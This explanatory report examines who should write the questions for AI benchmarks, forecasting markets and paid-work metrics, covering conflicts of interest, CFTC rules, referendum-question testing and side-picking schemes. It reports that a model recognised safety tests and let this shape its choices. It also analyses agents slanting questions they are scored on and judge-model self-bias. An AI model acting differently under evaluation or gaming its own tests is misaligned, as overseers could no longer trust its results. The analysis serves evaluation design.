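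Models also help to interpret the results. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic checked whether Mythos 5.2, released in November, treated its safety tests as tests. An investigator examined readings of the model's internal activity, and a judge model scored each test conversation from 1 to 10. In 43% of the conversations, the score indicated that the model had recognised a test and let this affect a substantive choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If the judge belongs to the same family as the model under test, it could have the self-bias that researchers have measured on other benchmarks.

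Outside evaluators can provide a check that the model had no part in building, though the check is not always fully independent. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release, without payment, and concluded that it was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based that conclusion partly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

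## Who should write the questions

METR tested Mythos 5.2 without payment, so METR had nothing obvious to gain from a high score, although Anthropic could still edit the summary. Markets, contests and buyers of AI services could also have someone other than the answering agent write the questions. The main candidates are the agent's counterparties (including a contest rival or a buyer of its work), the platform that hosts the question, an independent author with no stake in the answer, and a public body.

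| Author | Conflict of interest | Knowledge of the subject | Cost per question | Range of questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answering agent | Gains from its own answer | Often deep, even on niche subjects | Very low | Almost unlimited |
| Counterparties | Gain when the agent does badly | Know what they need from the answer | Their own time, plus any bargaining | Whatever they bet on or buy |
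| The platform | Earns more when people trade more | Broad, seldom deep | Staff time and legal checks | Mostly popular subjects |
| An independent author | Depends on who pays | Varies | Minutes to days of expert time | Whatever someone will fund |
| A public body | Political more than financial | Strong on wording and law | Weeks or months of work | A few questions of public importance |

### The case for agents, and the case against

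On narrow subjects, the best-informed question writer will often also want to answer the question. An agent that follows container shipping all day knows which ports publish their figures late, which ones revise them, and which of next quarter's figures are in doubt. A generalist might set a threshold that everyone in the trade knows the port will pass.

The large exchanges leave out many such subjects. *It's Not Gambling* complains that crypto prices draw far more trading on prediction markets than share prices do, and that bets on which words a speaker will use draw heavy volume while more useful markets don't exist. The blogger wants markets for academic research and for insuring against unusual risks. A small importer worried about delays at one port is unlikely to find a contract on them today.

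Agents also write questions quickly and cheaply. FutureSearch's system wrote 14,073 full questions in a few weeks, and a BenchMaker test question costs half a cent. People would struggle to write enough good questions, because strong models use them up quickly.

The question author's stake also has some value, because an author who trusts its own forecast may offer the first price in a new market when nobody else will. *Prediction markets* (Gerlacher and Cohen, 2026) explains that this is risky because, if news breaks while the offer is open, whoever sees it first can trade at the old price.

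But a platform can get most of these benefits without letting the agent that drafts a question also answer it. For example, it can have one model write questions about shipping and let others bet on them. This doesn't work if an agent will share what it knows only when it can profit from it.

Letting agents write the questions they are scored or paid on can do harm even when the agents are honest. Self-bias in benchmarks and unhelpful problems in self-play training both appeared without any plan to cheat. An agent that did plan to cheat could write many drafts and publish whichever suited it best.

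Such a question is also harder to catch when an agent writes quickly. One person would need about 1,170 hours to read 14,073 questions at five minutes each, so each question is likely to get few careful readers.

Much therefore depends on how often the only author competent to write the questions will also be answering them. This should be rare for a general benchmark, since several companies have models that can write one, but it may be common for a market on a single port.

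### Counterparties and platforms

Letting the buyer define success instead of the vendor reverses the conflict of interest. If Intercom's customers could define a resolved conversation, they might count only those in which someone wrote back to say thanks. But buyers know things the vendor doesn't, such as how many people call back angry the next day. When models compete by setting problems for one another, each has the same power over its rivals, but a model that is better at writing problems than at solving them still benefits.

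The two sides can also negotiate the wording. That makes sense for a large contract between two companies, but few people would negotiate over a 99-cent support conversation. Banks and investors that trade derivatives have less to negotiate because they adopt standard definitions from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, a trade association whose members come from both sides of those trades.

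A platform usually has no bet on the answer, but it benefits when people trade. Gerlacher and Cohen report that in a Kalshi market on US petrol prices, a trader who accepts an existing offer pays a fee of between 7 cents and $1.75 per 100 contracts. Fees are usually highest when the price is near 50 cents and the outcome is most uncertain. This encourages an exchange to ask uncertain questions that many people care about, which is mostly what readers of forecasts want. But it gives the exchange little reason to write a question that interests only a dozen importers.

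Kalshi also has its own trading team, Kalshi Trading, which offers prices to other traders. Kalshi's co-founder Luana Lopes Lara says the company keeps the team strictly separate and gives it no inside information. Without that separation, the same company would write the question, trade on it and declare the answer, as Terminator2 did with play money. Gerlacher and Cohen call for a survey of how well financial companies enforce such separations.

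### What American law requires of an exchange

Until 2000, an American exchange needed approval from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) to list a contract. Since then, exchanges have been able to certify their own contracts and list them without waiting for approval. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations*, a CFTC proposal from June 2026, describes the regulator's limited options if it finds a problem after listing. The CFTC can suspend the listing while it pursues a false certification case or a petition to change the contract's terms, or it can bring an enforcement case against the exchange.

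Certification leaves the checking mainly to the exchange, and the number of contracts has grown. Gerlacher and Cohen cite CFTC figures showing that prediction markets used to list about five event contracts a year and certified about 1,600 in 2025, or more than six per working day.

An exchange may list only contracts that are not readily susceptible to manipulation. It must also enforce each contract's terms and watch for trading that could distort the price or disrupt settlement. According to *Game Plan or Game Changer*, a briefing by the law firm Katten, the CFTC reminded exchanges in an advisory of this listing rule and of their duty to monitor trading as it happens.

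A five-minute contract that settles on a single Bitcoin price is an obvious concern under the manipulation rule, because traders can push the price. The rule applies less clearly to a slanted question, which an exchange can settle exactly as written without anyone interfering with a price or an event. CFTC rules also prohibit schemes to defraud traders. A deliberate trap might count as one, but a model's unintended bias toward questions that suit it probably wouldn't.

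The June proposal deals with wording more directly. Under it, the CFTC would consider whether a contract's settlement criteria were clear, objective and publicly verifiable, and whether the exchange had a suitable way to settle disputes. Terms that were "ambiguous, overly complex, or potentially misleading" would count against the contract. The CFTC would apply these tests only to contracts that involve unlawful activity, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or a similar activity that it names by rule, and no single factor would decide the result.

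The disputes over Zelenskyy's suit and Strategy's bitcoin sale took place on Polymarket's international platform. Neither subject would seem to qualify for this review even on an American exchange, but a contract on the Iran peace deal might, because it concerns a war.

A bet on an agent's own conduct could also fall outside the review, for a different reason. The statute defines the events in question as beyond the control of the parties to the contract, but an agent that holds shares in a market on whether it will publish a report controls the event. The exchange would then have to rely on the manipulation rule to refuse the contract.

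The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December 2026 (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). CoinLab's *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets* (2026) describes a two-step test of whether the contract involves a listed activity and, if so, whether it is contrary to the public interest. The rule takes effect 60 days after its official publication. A review can last up to 90 days and must begin within ten days of listing, so a question that closes within a week could end before its review has to start.

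The day before, the CFTC had proposed separate protections for retail traders. CoinLab's *CFTC proposes new retail investor protections rule* (2026) says the protections cover marketing, incentive programs and direct clearing (handling customers' trades without a broker).

### Could Polymarket users write the questions?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, has argued for a site where users create and resolve real-money markets and earn a percentage of the trading. *It's Not Gambling* quotes his account of why Polymarket didn't offer this. The company cited regulation, the risk that poorly written criteria would reflect badly on it, and always having more urgent work.

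*Polymarket Opens the Pipes*, by van Haaster, describes a smaller step that Polymarket took in early 2026. Any user can now pay rewards to people who post offers close to the current price in a chosen market. In van Haaster's example, someone who wants to place a $50,000 trade in a quiet market puts up $100 over five days to attract other traders. The sponsor influences which questions people trade on but doesn't write them. An informed trader could, in effect, pay people to take the other side of its trades, and van Haaster passes on one trader's warning that a sponsor might know much more than the people it attracts.

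When van Haaster wrote, Polymarket had only hinted at letting users create markets and earn fees. *It's Not Gambling* put the chance of a launch on the international platform at about 15% by the end of 2026 and 25% by the end of 2027, and the chance of a US launch by the end of 2026 at less than 5%. The main legal obstacle in the United States remains in December, because the CFTC's new rule amends the regulation on public-interest reviews, and a different regulation covers self-certification. A user could suggest a question, but the exchange would have to certify it and take responsibility for it.

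*It's Not Gambling* also argues that American rules would exclude user-created markets with little trading. The passage the blogger quotes doesn't quite support this, because it concerns the market that supplies the settlement price, such as a commodity market, not trading in the contract itself. A contract that settles on a court ruling might have few traders and still be hard to manipulate.

Supporters of user-created markets say they cover a wider range of subjects. Critics expect spam, ambiguous rules and duplicate markets that split the same traders. A fee need not give the creator a reason to prefer one answer, since someone who earned 1% of $500,000 in trading would get $5,000 whichever side won. The conflict becomes serious if the creator can also hold shares or declare the answer. The blogger proposes a compromise in which users submit questions and traders vote on which to list.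 Creators would earn no fees, and only questions with clear public criteria would be allowed. This would draw on users' knowledge but leave the final wording to the exchange.

### How Britain tests a referendum question

When the British government proposes a UK-wide referendum, the Electoral Commission, an independent public body, must report on whether voters will understand the question. In May 2015 the government proposed "Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union?", with Yes and No as the answers. The Commission tested this wording in interviews and group discussions with members of the public, and asked campaigners and language experts for their views.

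People generally understood the question, but some thought it was biased because it mentioned only one of the two outcomes and gave that side the word Yes. In September the Commission recommended adding "or leave the European Union" and replacing Yes and No with "Remain a member of the European Union" and "Leave the European Union". The government accepted, and the June 2016 ballot used the new wording. The Commission had earlier persuaded the Scottish government to drop "Do you agree" from its question on independence, because the phrase might lead people towards Yes.

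This process divides powers that a market's author usually holds alone. The government chose the subject, the Commission tested the words and Parliament made the final decision. Testing one question took about three months, which is reasonable for such an important vote but would be impossible for most markets. After testing, voters could tell which box meant leaving, but the ballot still did not specify what relationship with the European Union would follow.

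In a version of the test that takes less work, a platform could show ten readers a draft rule and a few possible events, such as a sale that a company announces a day late, and ask how the contract should resolve in each case. If the readers disagreed, the platform could revise the rule before anyone bet. At five minutes per reader for each contract, testing 1,600 contracts would take about 1,330 hours, less than a year's work for one employee. The test would catch gaps whether or not anyone had planted them, but only if someone thought to ask about an event that exposed them.

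Public bodies have their own interests, and these can change with the government. In 2026 the CFTC withdrew its 2024 proposal on event contracts, which its chairman, Michael Selig, called the previous administration's "frolic into merit regulation" (CFTC, 2026). Shaw (2026), in *The CFTC Is Tying Its Own Hands on Prediction Markets*, calls the current regulators "industry-friendly" and accuses them of misapplying the law. *It's Not Gambling* notes that Donald Trump Jr. advises both Polymarket and Kalshi, and that his father's social network has planned its own prediction market. None of this shows that the CFTC has let through any particular badly worded contract, but it is a reason not to assume that a regulator is neutral just because it doesn't trade.

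### Outside evaluators of AI models

AI companies have begun giving outsiders a larger role in testing. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners regulators place inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

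In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These evaluators can build their own tasks, as METR does, as well as review a company's tests. But access and the right to publish don't by themselves let an evaluator decide which test a model must pass before the company releases it. OpenAI also has some say in what outsiders examine, through the agreed scope.

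It matters whether an evaluator writes the questions or only reviews them, because a reviewer mostly sees the questions the company asked. A reviewer can report a wrong answer key or a suspiciously convenient threshold, but is less likely to notice that nobody tested for a particular kind of sabotage. Inside access helps with both jobs, since an evaluator who knows what a model was trained on can avoid questions the model has already seen.

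The company could use its knowledge of the model to suggest topics, while the evaluator writes some of the tests and keeps them secret until the model has taken them. The two would agree in advance what a bad result would mean. The evaluator would then control the wording and difficulty of those tests, and the company could not change a test after seeing the score.

### Rules for an author who also answers

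The simplest rule is to forbid authors from having a stake in their own questions. MathDuels does this in part by excluding a model's attempts at its own problems. A ban works well when the organisers know who everyone is, but on an open platform an agent can trade from another account. The ban also needs to cover other models from the same company, because M-GATE's method of choosing questions affected such models too. The main drawback is that a ban deters specialists who would write a good question only in order to bet on it, and sometimes nobody else is willing to write one.

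Requiring authors to disclose their positions is easier. If traders know that the author holds NO, they can look for clauses that favour NO. But the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model gains even though the judge knows his aims, and disclosing a position doesn't reveal the drafts the author threw away. A platform could make agents write their drafts on its own system and publish every version, although an agent could try out drafts elsewhere first.

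A platform could also require ten draft questions and pick one at random. An author with private knowledge about only one of them would then rarely benefit from that knowledge, but the rule would fail if the author could slant all ten.

A writer can lose a bond over a bad question, but Augur's experience shows that a deposit fixed before trading can be far smaller than the profit from a bad question. Fixed wording would have prevented Polymarket's late change to the Strategy market, but it would also preserve honest mistakes and any trap in the original text. A fixed AI judge has the same weakness, since the writer can test wording on it beforehand. A platform could let someone who holds no shares in the market write clarifications, and annul the market if the original text made no sense.

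Contract law has another rule, *contra proferentem*. If a term has two reasonable meanings, the court prefers the one that is worse for whoever drafted it. Courts often apply the rule to insurance policies, because the insurer writes the policy and the customer can only accept or refuse it. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, if a term in a consumer's contract with a business is unclear, the meaning that favors the consumer applies.

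The rule suits paid work well. Intercom's terms conflict on whether it charges when a customer asks for a person and then stops replying. Under the rule, those terms would be read against Intercom, so there would be no charge. That would give Intercom a reason to write clearer terms, whether the conflict was deliberate or an oversight.

The rule is harder to apply in a market, because other traders may hold the same position as the author. If the author holds NO and the resolver reads a doubtful clause as YES, every other NO holder loses too. Traders would have to know the author's position to know what the question meant. The author could also exploit the rule by openly holding ten NO shares and secretly buying a thousand YES shares, so that the ambiguity it wrote resolves as YES.

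### Letting the counterparty pick the side

Two children can share a cake fairly if one cuts it and the other chooses a piece. A bet can work the same way. The author writes the question and names a price for YES, then the counterparty picks a side and the author must take the other.

Suppose both of them think the chance of YES is *q*, and the author names a price *p*. If *p* is below *q*, the counterparty takes YES and expects to gain *q* − *p*. If *p* is above *q*, the counterparty takes NO and expects to gain *p* − *q*. The author's expected gain is therefore

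−|*q* − *p*|.

This is never positive and is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the author does best by naming the price it believes is fair.

The result depends on both sides reading the terms the same way. Suppose readers think a YES share is worth 0.70, but a clause they overlooked makes it worth 0.20. An author who sets the price at 0.60 can expect them to buy YES because it looks underpriced. The author collects 0.60 for a share worth 0.20, gaining 0.40 on average. If a reader notices the clause and buys NO instead, the author loses 0.40 on average.

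| Price named for YES | Side an ordinary reader takes | Author's gain from an ordinary reader | Author's gain from a reader who spots the clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | YES | 0 | 0 |
| 0.40 | YES | +0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.60 | YES | +0.40 | −0.40 |
| 0.69 | YES | +0.49 | −0.49 |
| 0.80 | NO | −0.60 | −0.60 |

The rule therefore doesn't remove the profit from a hidden clause, but it does make the clause dangerous to use. If a share *f* of readers spot it, and the author names a price between 0.20 and 0.70, its expected gain per bet is

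(1 − 2*f*)(*p* − 0.20).

The author makes money only if fewer than half the readers spot the clause. At a price of 0.60, the author gains 0.16 on average if 30% of readers spot the clause and loses 0.08 if 60% do.

Suppose an author only offers to sell YES shares at 0.60. Readers who spot the clause decline, and the author still gains from everyone else. If 60% of readers spotted the clause, the author would make an average of 0.16 per reader approached. Under the side-picking rule, by contrast, readers who spot the clause can take the author's money.

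Whether a trap makes money depends on the share of money that careful readers control, which can be much larger than their share of the crowd. Gerlacher and Cohen cite an analysis in which 2% of Polymarket's traders accounted for 90% of its volume. If those traders also read the rules closely, a trap would be a poor bet in a popular market. In a small market, the author might face only people who had read just the headline. A platform should also limit the size of each bet, or one careful reader could bankrupt an honest author who had made a drafting mistake.

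Resolving doubts about a clause against its drafter can strengthen the side-picking rule. In the same example, if the resolver finds the clause doubtful and adopts the ordinary reading, the share is worth 0.70 and the author loses 0.10 instead of gaining 0.40. If this happens with probability *a*, the author's expected gain from an ordinary reader is 0.40 − 0.50*a*, so the trick is profitable on average whenever *a* is below 0.8. Resolving doubts this way therefore deters vague clauses, which a resolver is more likely to find doubtful, far better than clear ones in a long text that few people finish.

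The author can also still profit from private knowledge. If everyone else puts the chance at 50% and the author knows that it is 80%, the author can set the YES price at 0.51. Others take NO, and the author buys YES for 0.29 less than it is worth. Banning this ordinary reward for knowing more would drive away the specialists the platform wants to attract.

The same idea has limits in paid work. Suppose a vendor forecasts that its agent will resolve 67% of conversations, and the buyer can choose between paying $0.99 per resolution and a flat $0.66 per conversation. Overstating the forecast gains the vendor nothing, because the buyer can pay per resolution. But if the vendor writes a loose definition that counts people who gave up as resolved, both options become more expensive. Weitzman's bonus scheme doesn't prevent this either.

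### The interests of independent authors

Independent authors avoid most of these problems, but they have interests too. FutureSearch, for example, sells forecasting agents and benefits if people treat forecasting as an important measure of AI. An academic who writes a benchmark may want it to be hard enough to attract attention. METR needs AI companies to keep giving it access.

These authors also decide what gets asked. A benchmark made up mostly of mathematics favours models that are good at mathematics, even if every question is fair. A risk that no funder cares about may go untested for years. Readers can allow for an answering agent's obvious bias, but they may not think to check whether an author who seems neutral has influenced the results. This is a serious objection, and paying authors a flat fee doesn't resolve it.

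A question writer who cares about the subject probably does less damage than one who gains from a particular answer. If a writer cares too much about mathematics, the result is a mathematics test, which others can accurately describe as one and supplement with tests of other subjects. A writer who gains from a particular answer can also corrupt each question's wording, answer key and deadline, and readers may not notice.

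Using several authors helps if their interests differ. If a model gains an advantage of 0.1 on questions from an author who favours it, its overall advantage shrinks to about 0.014 when only one author in seven favours it, but to about 0.057 when four do. A benchmark that seven firms write for the same large customer may therefore be less independent than it looks.

Traders, buyers and the agents themselves could also nominate topics, including the obscure ones they know best, while an author with no stake writes the questions. The shipping agent could propose a market on its port and explain which figures the port later revises. The author would set the threshold, deadline and rule, and the agent could then bet like any other trader.
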